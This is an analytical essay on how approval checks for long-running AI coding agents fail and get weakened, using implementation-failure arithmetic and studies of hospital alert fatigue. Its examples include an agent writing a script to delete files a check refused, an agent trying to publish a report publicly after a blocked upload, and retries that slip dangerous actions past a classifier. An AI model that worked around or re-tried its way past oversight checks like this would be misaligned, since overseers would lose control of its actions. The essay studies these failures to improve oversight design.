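# How stacked approval checks in long AI agent tasks create pressure to weaken oversight

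## Approval checks in long agent tasks, and how they get weakened

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files or sending messages. It looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. A step is an action that someone could check before it runs. An approval check is any point at which a person, a rule or a model must allow an action before it goes ahead.

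Developers put checks inside the task because testing beforehand and inspecting the result afterwards both leave gaps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain these gaps in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and testing long sequences takes far more resources than testing single answers. Agents can also silently delete files, make private data public or make unauthorised payments, and a review of the finished work comes too late to prevent this. That leaves supervision while the agent runs, which policy documents usually call keeping a "human in the loop". The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard.

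Rules and AI models can also check an agent's actions. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, uses both alongside human approval, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how to combine them. In Manual mode, the software stops and asks the developer before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Developers can also write standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions in advance. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, is an automated reviewer that checks actions in the developer's place. It blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to stem from hostile text that the agent has read.

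A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, whatever it tries. People have to set those limits in advance, but they don't have to judge each action.

### One coding task, counted

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace an outdated date-handling library throughout an online shop's code. The agent reads the code, changes the files that use the old library, runs the tests, fixes what broke and hands the result to a colleague. The numbers below are invented, but the approval prompts follow Claude Code's rules. The last column shows accept-edits mode, which allows file edits and simple file commands inside the project folder without an approval prompt.

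| Action | Steps | Prompts in Manual mode | Prompts in accept-edits mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing files | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Deleting an old settings file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running the tests | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Installing the new library | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recording the change, uploading it, asking a colleague to merge it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 102 | 62 | 16 |

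A standing rule that always allows the test command would remove twelve more prompts. The remaining four are arguably the ones worth a person's time, since they bring in outside code or send the shop's code out. But tests are programs, so an agent that can edit the test files and run them without asking can run almost anything. In auto mode, the developer might see no prompts during the same task, because the classifier reviews the actions instead.

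### How long agents work unaided

Tasks have grown much longer than this one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this growth by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that would take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

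If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. If the number of steps grows in proportion, the 62 prompts in the example become about 620. This is a rough estimate, since an agent can put fifty edits in one script and trigger one check instead of fifty, but longer tasks generally involve more actions and therefore more approval prompts.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a human when an agent has a one in two chance of completing it, not how many hours the agent spends running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than paid work and reports that agents do worse on messier ones. The human times in the new set of tasks are also mostly estimates, as Faisal reported. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included.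 The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's.

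If Naam is right, forecasts of what agents can reliably finish need a large correction. Estimates of the load on approval checks need a smaller one, because an agent meets a check whenever it attempts an action, whether or not the task later succeeds. Companies already let agents run unattended for long stretches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one customer, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, that runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning.

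### False blocks, misses and what follows them

A check can fail by stopping an acceptable action (a false block) or by letting a dangerous one through (a miss). In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its announcement of the classifier, Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may occasionally block benign actions and may allow risky ones when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the environment.

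The false block rate is the share of acceptable actions that a reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Suppose an automated reviewer sees 1,000 acceptable actions and 10 dangerous ones, and stops 20 of the acceptable actions and 9 of the dangerous ones. Its false block rate is 2 per cent and its miss rate is 10 per cent, but 20 of its 29 blocks were mistaken. When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks will be mistaken even if the reviewer seldom stops acceptable actions, and the people who handle those blocks will come to expect false alarms.

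Some false blocks involve no judgement about the action. When Claude Code asks a server to review an action and gets no verdict, for instance because the request timed out, it denies the action rather than run it unreviewed. This is cautious, but it means that a network fault can stop a step in the task.

After a block, the agent may recover by finding an acceptable way to continue. For example, an agent that may not install a library from an unknown site might install it from the company's approved collection instead. If the agent cannot recover, the next step is escalation, which passes the action to a person for a decision. Anthropic reports that Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

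An agent that hits an obstacle has recovered only if its new route is acceptable. Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. No check had refused the upload, but the classifier still had to stop the agent's workaround from leaking data.

People can get past a check by overriding or bypassing it. In an override, a person sees a warning and proceeds anyway, as when a developer reads that a command will erase unsaved changes and approves it. In a bypass, the work proceeds without the check, as when a developer starts the session with prompts turned off. An override may well be correct, since the person may know something that the check does not take into account. It also leaves a decision that others can examine later, which a bypass may not. A bypass can also be partial. For example, Claude Code's bypassPermissions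 mode removes nearly all prompts, but rules that forbid an action still block it.

### Three costs

The first problem with approval checks is that they sometimes block good work. When the agent can't recover from a wrongful block, it loses that step and sometimes everything that depended on it. Even when it recovers, it may spend effort on a detour or settle for a worse result. Each check has a small chance of wrongly blocking the agent, so the chance of finishing a task without a wrongful block shrinks as checks are added.

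Each check also takes human attention, even when the answer is right. At twenty seconds a prompt, the 62 prompts in the example take about 21 minutes, and 620 would take nearly three and a half hours. Reading time understates the burden. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a conscientious approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, and foresee consequences, all while using the agent to get their own work done. Anthropic says that prompts require a developer to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and users approve nearly all of the prompts.

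Approval checks also make agents wait. An agent that asks a question at 11 p.m. and gets its answer at 8 a.m. has lost nine hours to a decision that took seconds. Claude Code's original default was to ask about every file write and every command, and Anthropic conceded that this meant a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Checks can stop work as well as delay it. When a developer runs Claude Code from a script with nobody present, and hasn't set up another way to approve actions, the software denies any action that needs approval.

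The demand on people's attention, the delay and the amount of good work blocked do not rise and fall together, so it helps to consider them separately. An automated reviewer saves human attention and most of the waiting, but it may block more good work than a person who knows what the task is for. With a standing rule, decisions are immediate and need no one's attention once the rule is written, but a bad rule can repeatedly block the same acceptable action. A person who approves everything on sight blocks no good work and causes little delay, but provides no oversight.

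### Where oversight gives way

When these costs build up, somebody usually finds a way to reduce them. Oversight can give way in four places.

An approval check can weaken when the reviewer stops reading requests carefully. Suppose a developer has approved forty harmless test runs and file edits since lunch. The next prompt looks like the others, and the developer approves it before reading that the command deletes a folder of customer records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention as requests pile up. The approval process is formally unchanged, since a person still approved every action.

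The user or the organisation can switch the check off. A developer who wants a task finished by Monday might start the agent on Friday evening with all prompts disabled. A manager might change the setting for the whole team after hearing too often that the agent is stuck. Unlike the distracted reviewer, these people weaken the check deliberately. Their choice is often reasonable from their point of view, because they deal with the delay every day and the accident that the check might prevent may never happen.

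The designer of the check can make it more lenient. For example, a software company gets many complaints that its automated reviewer blocks ordinary uploads. Its engineers adjust the reviewer to stop only the most suspicious ones, and the complaints end, but some of the uploads that now pass leak data. Customers have no easy way to tell that the check is weaker, because they see the same screen as before. The adjustment may still be right if there were many false blocks and there are few extra misses, but knowing this requires measuring both.

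Finally, the agent itself can weaken a check by working around it. For example, a check might refuse a command to delete a set of files. The agent then writes and runs a short program that deletes the same files. This works because the check looks only for the delete command. An agent could do this without being hostile to oversight, if it treats the refusal as just another technical obstacle to finishing the task.

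None of the four requires anyone to decide that oversight is unimportant. The pressure comes from the burden that approvals add at each step, on tasks whose steps keep increasing. Those who have studied the problem disagree about the remedy. Anthropic's answer is to have a classifier handle routine approvals instead of people. Mitchell and colleagues, in a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, argue that extended use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight needs. They want developers to design agents around the overseer's attention, with deliberate points of friction, and employers to rotate reviewers.

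That disagreement reflects a more general question, which is whether anyone can build oversight that takes about as much human time, and stops about as much good work, on a task of 10,000 steps as on one of 100. Deleting every check would also meet this standard, so a design must also keep the miss rate, meaning how often dangerous actions get through, from rising as it reduces human time and blocked work.

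## How the chance of finishing falls as approvals are added

Political scientists worked out the arithmetic of stacked approvals long before AI agents existed, while trying to explain why government programmes stalled. The classic account is *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, first published in 1973.

The US Economic Development Administration wanted to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland. It would pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire them. As O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*, funding was available, local actors seemed to favour the plan and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character", such as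 the need to reach a great many agreements and then keep to them.

### Seventy agreements in a row

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, where the programme needed a go-ahead to continue. Several parties often had to consent at the same point, so the programme needed 70 separate agreements.

Suppose each agreement has the same probability p, independent of the others, and a single refusal ends the programme. The chance of getting the first two agreements is p × p, and the chance of getting all 70 is p⁷⁰.

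| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Agreements that bring the chance below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 3% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 4 |

Even if each office agrees to 95 per cent of requests, a programme that needs 70 approvals in a row will be stopped 97 times out of 100. To give the whole programme a 90 per cent chance, each approval would need a chance of about 99.85 per cent. Hill and Hupe conclude in their textbook *Implementing Public Policy* that cooperation at each link has to be very close to complete, or many small shortfalls add up to a large one. They trace the term "implementation deficit" to this argument.

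The calculation also explains why nobody in such a chain feels responsible for the result. Each office has a good record, and the failure shows up only when all their approval rates are multiplied together.

Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that "the remarkable thing is that new programs work at all" (quoted in Hayes 2002, *Can Implementation Work?*). But plenty of programmes do work, even though p⁷⁰ gives them almost no chance of success at reasonable values of p, so at least one of the assumptions behind that formula must often be false.

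### Four ways around a refusal

Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, kept the probability theory but relaxed the assumption that agreements are independent, and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. The tactics Bowen suggests to people running a programme include asking again after a refusal (persistence), combining several agreements into one (packaging), using early agreements to win later ones (a bandwagon), and dropping parts of the policy so that it needs fewer agreements.

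The table below applies each tactic to a programme that needs 70 agreements, each with an 80 per cent chance of being reached. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Bowen.

| Tactic | Example | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 agreements, one try each | about 1 in 6 million |
| Persistence | Up to three tries for each agreement | 57% |
| Packaging | Ten packages of seven, each with an 80% chance | 11% |
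| Bandwagon | First ten at 80%, the other sixty at 99% | 6% |
| Dropping parts | 20 agreements remain | 1% |

With three tries, an agreement fails only if every try fails, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. The chance of getting each agreement is therefore 0.992, and the chance of getting all 70 is 0.992⁷⁰, or about 57 per cent. A fourth try would raise that chance to 89 per cent. With a limit of three tries, getting through all 70 agreements takes only about 17 more requests on average than asking once for each.

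These gains depend on how people refuse. Asking again helps when the first refusal was partly luck, such as when an official was busy or a form was incomplete, but an official who objects on principle will refuse all three times. Packaging helps if the parties accept seven items together as readily as one. If they go through the package item by item and reject it over any of them, the chance is the same as before. A bandwagon effect can also lower the chance, since an early refusal may encourage others. Dropping parts of the policy makes it easier to finish partly because it changes what counts as finished.

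Retrying can also overturn correct refusals, not just mistaken ones. If a check on an AI agent misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions and each verdict is independent, an agent that tries the same dangerous action three times will get it through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A system that allows retries therefore has to distinguish an agent that has changed its plan from one that is repeating the same request.

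Hill and Hupe, drawing on Bowen, also point out that the parties to these agreements usually deal with each other more than once. An agency that obstructs a partner today may need that partner's help next year. They suggest that game theory, which studies how people choose when the outcome depends on others' choices, may suit this situation better than a chain of probabilities, and that cooperation then looks much more likely.

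This argument doesn't apply well to an automated reviewer, which gains nothing from staying on good terms with an agent. It applies better to human reviewers, who have to keep working with the colleagues whose requests they reject. But the incentive that makes them likely to cooperate can also make them too lenient.

### How far to trust the formula

Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) re-examined the model after Bowen and argued that its supposed proof depends on the assumptions and computations behind it, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out.

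The table of p⁷⁰ shows how much the first two objections matter. Lowering p from 99 to 95 per cent cuts the chance of success from about even to 3 per cent, so anyone free to choose p can get the conclusion they want. Nobody had measured p in Oakland. The formula shows that needing 70 agreements could have been enough to stop a programme that nearly everyone supported, but not that this is what stopped the Oakland programme.

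p⁷⁰ is the special case in which every agreement is necessary and every refusal is final. Many programmes can replace a missing partner or go ahead in a reduced form. Wildavsky also came to doubt the original model. According to Hill and Hupe, "Implementation as Evolution", a chapter he later wrote with Giandomenico Majone, treats making a policy and carrying it out as an interactive process. On that view, a programme that ends up with a smaller building may have adapted sensibly, though it would count as a failure under p⁷⁰.

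In *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, Najam (1995) reports that other scholars made similar complaints about the wave of case studies that included the book, finding them too tied to single cases and too pessimistic. He still credits the studies with showing that nobody can take implementation for granted.

Lack of data is a smaller problem for AI agents because software can record every request and verdict. Developers can use these records to estimate how often a check stops acceptable actions, although someone still has to judge which blocks were mistaken. The other objections still apply, because whether the formula fits an agent depends on whether a block ends the task and whether blocks are independent.

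### The same calculation for an agent

Suppose an agent's acceptable actions must pass n checks during a task, each with a false block rate of f. If any false block ends the task, the agent finishes only if it passes all n checks, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ. This is the Oakland formula with 1 − f in place of p.

Now suppose that the agent recovers from a share r of the false blocks. Each check then has three possible outcomes:

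- The check allows the action, with probability 1 − f.
- The check blocks the action and the agent recovers, with probability f × r.
- The check blocks the action and the agent cannot recover, with probability f × (1 − r).

Only the last outcome ends the task, so the chance of getting past one check is 1 − f(1 − r), and the chance of getting past all n is (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ. The table uses the false block rate of 0.4 per cent that Anthropic has reported for the classifier in Claude Code.

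| Checks | No recovery | Half of blocks recovered | 95% of blocks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 82% | 98% |
| 500 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 14% | 82% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

These figures cover only the effect of false blocks, but an agent can also fail because it cannot do the work. If the software passes an unrecovered block to a person instead of ending the task, the same figures give the chance of finishing without anyone stepping in.

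When f is small, the chance of finishing depends almost entirely on the expected number of blocks that end the task, n × f × (1 − r). The chance falls to one half when this number reaches about 0.7. At a false block rate of 0.4 per cent, that happens after 173 checks if the agent never recovers from a false block, and after about 3,500 if it recovers from 95 per cent of them.

Recovering from 95 per cent of blocks therefore lets the agent work through twenty times as many checks with the same chance of finishing. This gain is fixed, so if the number of checks doubled every 3.6 months, as the time horizons METR measures do, growth would use it up in about sixteen months. Further gains would require recovering from more of the remaining blocks. Going from 95 to 99 per cent, for instance, would multiply the number of checks the agent can manage by another five.

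Blocks that the agent recovers from still count towards Claude Code's limit of twenty per session. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent meets on average four false blocks in 1,000 checks and forty in 10,000, so false blocks alone would reach the limit after about 5,000 checks. A fixed limit on the number of blocks becomes stricter as tasks get longer. A limit on the share of blocked actions would not have this effect, but it would let more blocked attempts accumulate before a person looked at them.

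### Why longer tasks favour a more lenient check

A developer who is happy with how often an agent finishes short tasks will want longer tasks to finish about as often. Suppose that false blocks may ruin no more than a share F of tasks. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 1 − F and solving for f gives

f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n), which is close to −ln(1 − F) / n when n is large.

With F at 10 per cent, this comes to about 0.105 / n. Allowing for recovery divides the result by 1 − r.

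| Checks | Highest false block rate without recovery | Highest false block rate with 95% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0105% | 0.21% |
| 10,000 | 0.00105% | 0.021% |

Recovery at 95 per cent makes the tolerable rate of wrongful stops twenty times higher at every task length, but that rate still falls in inverse proportion to the number of checks. A check that wrongly stops 0.4 per cent of actions is well within the limit for tasks with 100 checks, but its error rate is about twice the limit for tasks with 1,000 checks and about twenty times the limit for tasks with 10,000.

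The developer can lower the false block rate by building a better check or by making the existing one more lenient. Making it more lenient is usually quicker, but the check then misses more actions it should block.

Suppose a reviewer gives every action a suspicion score and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of acceptable and dangerous actions form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres four standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width). If the threshold is set so that the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of acceptable actions, the reviewer will miss 9 per cent of dangerous ones. In the next table, the threshold is raised just enough to keep the average number of false blocks at four per task.

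| Checks | False block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.004% | 48% |

The table shows how longer tasks create pressure to weaken oversight. The reviewer is as good at telling acceptable from dangerous actions in the bottom row as in the top row. But someone has adjusted it to keep the number of interruptions per task constant as tasks get longer, so in the bottom row it lets through almost half of the dangerous actions.

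Better reviewers could avoid this. In the example, the miss rate would stay at 9 per cent if the distance between the two curves grew from 4 standard deviations to 4.7 for tasks with 10,000 checks, and to 5.3 for tasks with 100,000. That's a fairly modest improvement for a hundredfold increase in length. But real scores may be less tidy than these curves. The same command to delete a database can be what the user wants or a disaster. A reviewer that sees only the command cannot tell which, so the improvement would have to come from information about what the user meant.

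### Misses add up as well

The case for loosening a check is weaker because longer tasks give the agent more opportunities to do something harmful. If a share d of the agent's attempted actions is dangerous, and the check misses a share m of those, each attempted action has a chance d × m of causing harm that the check should have prevented. Over n checked actions, the chance of at least one such miss is 1 − (1 − dm)ⁿ.

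Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the check misses 9 per cent of dangerous actions, as in the bell-curve example.

| Checked actions | Chance that a dangerous action goes ahead with no check | Chance with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 59% |

In a task of 10,000 actions, at least one dangerous action is almost certain to go ahead without a check, and the chance is still above 50 per cent with the check. If the developer raises the check's threshold to limit false blocks to four per task, the check misses 26 per cent of dangerous actions and the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 93 per cent.

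To keep this risk constant as n grows, the miss rate, like the false block rate, would have to shrink roughly as 1/n. Moving the threshold lowers one rate only by raising the other. The tasks where a check most reduces the chance of finishing, those with many approvals, are therefore also the ones where its users have the most to lose by weakening it.

Developers can also reduce d by training agents to attempt dangerous actions less often or by giving them access to fewer dangerous actions. If d fell tenfold each time tasks became ten times longer, the risk per task would stay the same with an unchanged check. The formula also counts all misses equally, although publishing a customer database does far more harm than overwriting a draft. A developer might accept many minor misses in exchange for very few serious ones.

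A different response is to add a second reviewer, so that every action needs two approvals. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, they both miss a given dangerous action 0.8 per cent of the time (0.09 × 0.09), and the chance of missing at least one in 10,000 actions falls from 59 to 8 per cent. However, either reviewer can block an acceptable action, so the false block rate nearly doubles. On a 1,000-action task where the agent cannot recover from a block, the chance of finishing falls from 2 per cent to 0.03 per cent. A second reviewer makes the task much safer, provided that the agent can recover from most blocks and the reviewers do not tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

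### When blocks come in clusters

All the formulas for agents so far assume that each check is independent. Real blocks are likely to be correlated, since whatever made a reviewer block one acceptable action will often make it block the next. For example, a reviewer that does not recognise a company's internal server might block every upload to it.

When false blocks are correlated, many more tasks can finish at the same average false block rate. Suppose each task has 1,000 checks, the average false block rate is 0.4 per cent, and a single block ends a task. If the blocks are independent, only 2 per cent of tasks finish. But if the reviewer handles 96 per cent of tasks perfectly and misunderstands the other 4 per cent, blocking one acceptable action in ten in those, the average rate is still 0.4 per cent and 96 per cent of tasks finish. Making the tasks longer would hardly affect that figure,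 because the tasks that the reviewer understands contain no false blocks.

So for a given average rate, the formula (1 − f)ⁿ can greatly underestimate the chance of finishing. Bowen's bandwagon relies on the same effect, since agreements that come together are easier to collect than those that come one by one. Alexander likewise suggested that programmes may need organisations to depend on one another to succeed.

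The unlucky 4 per cent of tasks, however, would each meet about a hundred false blocks if they ran to the end. Even an agent that recovered from 95 per cent of those blocks would finish fewer than one such task in a hundred. In practice it would probably recover less often, because the reviewer may reject the alternatives for the same reason it rejected the original action. A recovery rate measured on isolated blocks is a poor guide to how often an agent would recover in these tasks.

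Clusters also concentrate the pressure to remove the check among a few users, who find the agent unusable and have good reason to switch the check off, while most users have no complaint. If the blocks were independent, every user would meet a few and might put up with them. A developer who saw only an average of 0.4 per cent could not tell these situations apart, so it helps to count the tasks that contain a false block as well as the actions the check stops.

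A limit on consecutive blocks is one way to spot a cluster. If each check has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of a false block, three in a row would occur in only about one in 16,000 tasks of 1,000 checks. When an agent reaches Claude Code's limit of three, the cause is therefore almost certainly that the reviewer misunderstands the task or that the agent keeps attempting things it should not do, and a person can usually tell which.

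Misses can also cluster. A reviewer that fails to recognise one kind of dangerous action may let it through every time, even if its average miss rate is low. Having the same reviewer check the action again would then not help, and a second reviewer would help only if it could recognise that kind of action.

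## Medication alerts in hospitals

The formulas for stacked checks treat a reviewer's miss rate as fixed, no matter how many requests the reviewer has already handled. This assumption is doubtful for human reviewers. Hospitals have studied the problem since long before AI agents existed, because their software warns doctors about prescriptions all day.

When a doctor enters a drug and dose electronically, the prescribing software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies and sometimes test results. If the order triggers a rule, an alert window opens and blocks the order until the doctor responds. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, an alert about two interacting drugs describes the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommends extra monitoring, a different dose or stopping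 one of the drugs. The doctor can change the order, cancel it or override the alert, and some systems prompt for a reason when the doctor overrides.

Doctors usually override drug safety alerts. A review of 17 papers, reprinted in van der Sijs's thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), found override rates of 49 to 96 per cent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023.

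Researchers usually attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, medicine's name for approval fatigue. Van der Sijs ran the prescribing system at a Rotterdam hospital and began studying the problem after doctors there admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading the alerts. A high override rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful doctor will also override most alerts if most of them are wrong. To show fatigue, a study has to find that doctors respond less as the load grows, or that they override alerts they should have heeded.

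### Overload and desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two mechanisms of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, and they miss useful alerts among useless ones. In desensitisation, they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often.

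They tested both on the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. These are relative changes, so a 30 per cent fall would take an acceptance rate of 20 per cent down to 14 per cent.

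If the first figure describes cause and effect, adding reminders eventually reduces the total number accepted. A clinician who accepts 20 per cent of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the rate would fall to 14 per cent and the total to 0.56. With five, the total would fall to 0.49. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, which is about the number at which the total peaks.

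Clinicians who saw more patients or handled more visits in a year accepted reminders about as often as other clinicians did. This suggests that acceptance depends more on how many reminders arrive together and how many are repeats than on the total a clinician has dealt with. However, annual totals cannot show whether attention fades over a long afternoon.

The drug alerts gave the researchers less information because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall.

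To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. This was probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

Six reminders are a small sample. These clinicians also already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have stopped responding to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no significant change in how often clinicians accepted a narrow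 alert for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians accepted between 60 and 66 per cent of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024, so acceptance does not necessarily decline when an alert is rare and usually relevant.

Desensitisation and overload call for different remedies. If desensitisation is the problem, a hospital can retire old alerts or change how they look so that they seem new. Changing their look doesn't reduce overload, because doctors still have as many alerts to sort. The remedy for overload is to send fewer uninformative alerts, and Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with repeats for the same patient.

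The study was observational, and part of the pattern may reflect good judgement. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and also give clinicians better reasons to postpone routine care. Clinicians overrode 87.9 per cent of repeat reminders when they had overridden the first one, compared with 51.9 per cent when they had accepted it. The difference could reflect habit, but it could also arise because the reason for the first override still applies, as when a patient continues to refuse a vaccine.

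Comparisons between hospitals, however, have not shown a link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override. The review in van der Sijs's thesis found none, although it warned that there were few studies to compare. Ancker and colleagues cite a later study by Bryant and colleagues that also found no correlation.

These findings may be compatible. Hospitals use different software, and a hospital with a few badly chosen alerts can have a higher override rate than one with many good alerts. Ancker and colleagues removed that difference by comparing clinicians who all used the same system. The number of alerts by itself is probably a poor guide to how often doctors override them, and the share of alerts that tell the doctor something new is probably a better one.

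### Reminders, warnings and mandatory stops

Many hospitals sort alerts into tiers so that the serious ones stand out. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the system flagged 123,914 of more than 2.5 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions and assigned each flagged prescription to one of three levels.

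| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Not issued | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.91% |

Tang and colleagues interpret the bottom tier's results as alert fatigue and the contrast between the levels as a case for tiering. But the levels differ in what they let doctors do as well as in how serious they look. At the mandatory level, doctors could not issue a flagged prescription without revising it, so a rate near 100 per cent is little evidence that they were paying attention. At the reminder level, a doctor who read the alert and disagreed left the same record as one who never looked. Only the warning level offered a real choice, but disagreeing meant writing an explanation, while agreeing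 might mean changing one number. Some doctors may have revised a prescription to avoid writing the explanation.

The tiers also contained different kinds of problems. The hospital had downgraded alerts to reminders when the drug did not match the recorded diagnosis, and doctors nearly always issued those prescriptions. Most alerts about doses and quantities were warnings. A doctor can fix a wrong dose in seconds but has to rethink the treatment when the alert is about the drug itself.

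A single rule about a nasal spray accounted for 15,113 of the 40,877 stopped prescriptions. The ordering software filled in two sprays per nostril by default, which is the adult dose. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one per nostril. The review software treated the default number as the total for both nostrils, so in early 2024 it flagged only two to four of these prescriptions a month. Pharmacists found the mismatch and corrected the rule in April, and the software flagged 3,022 in May.

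Doctors readily corrected the dose once the software flagged it, as one would expect, since they hadn't chosen the number. If all 17,729 spray alerts were warnings, excluding them would lower the share stopped at that level from 54 to 43 per cent. Override rates also leave out errors that trigger no alert, such as the overdoses for children that the check let through for months.

Older comparisons also suggest that whether doctors override an alert depends more on the kind of problem it flags than on the level assigned to it. In one teaching hospital covered by van der Sijs's review, doctors overrode 85 per cent of high-level drug interaction alerts and 93 per cent of low-level ones, but only 27 per cent of high-level overdose alerts.

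*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues that seems to support tiered alerts more strongly. Clinicians accepted 100 per cent of the most severe interaction alerts where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34 per cent where it didn't. However, the perfect rate looks more like the result of a rule that kept clinicians from proceeding than of perfect attention.

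Van der Sijs came closer to testing the label's effect on its own by adding the level of seriousness to the text of existing alerts. Doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. The extra overrides could be an improvement if doctors used the label to skip trivial alerts faster, but the result suggests that a label alone does not make people comply. Most of the gap between levels in Shanghai probably comes from what each level required and which problems the hospital assigned to it. Attention may explain part of the rest, but the prescription records cannot show how much.

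Making every alert mandatory would also harm patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. The alert delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it, and some doctors stopped the warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early.

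### Thirty seconds to object

The Shanghai system had a second reviewer for some warnings. If a pharmacist was online when a doctor kept a flagged prescription and gave a reason, the software passed the case to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, the software approved the prescription.

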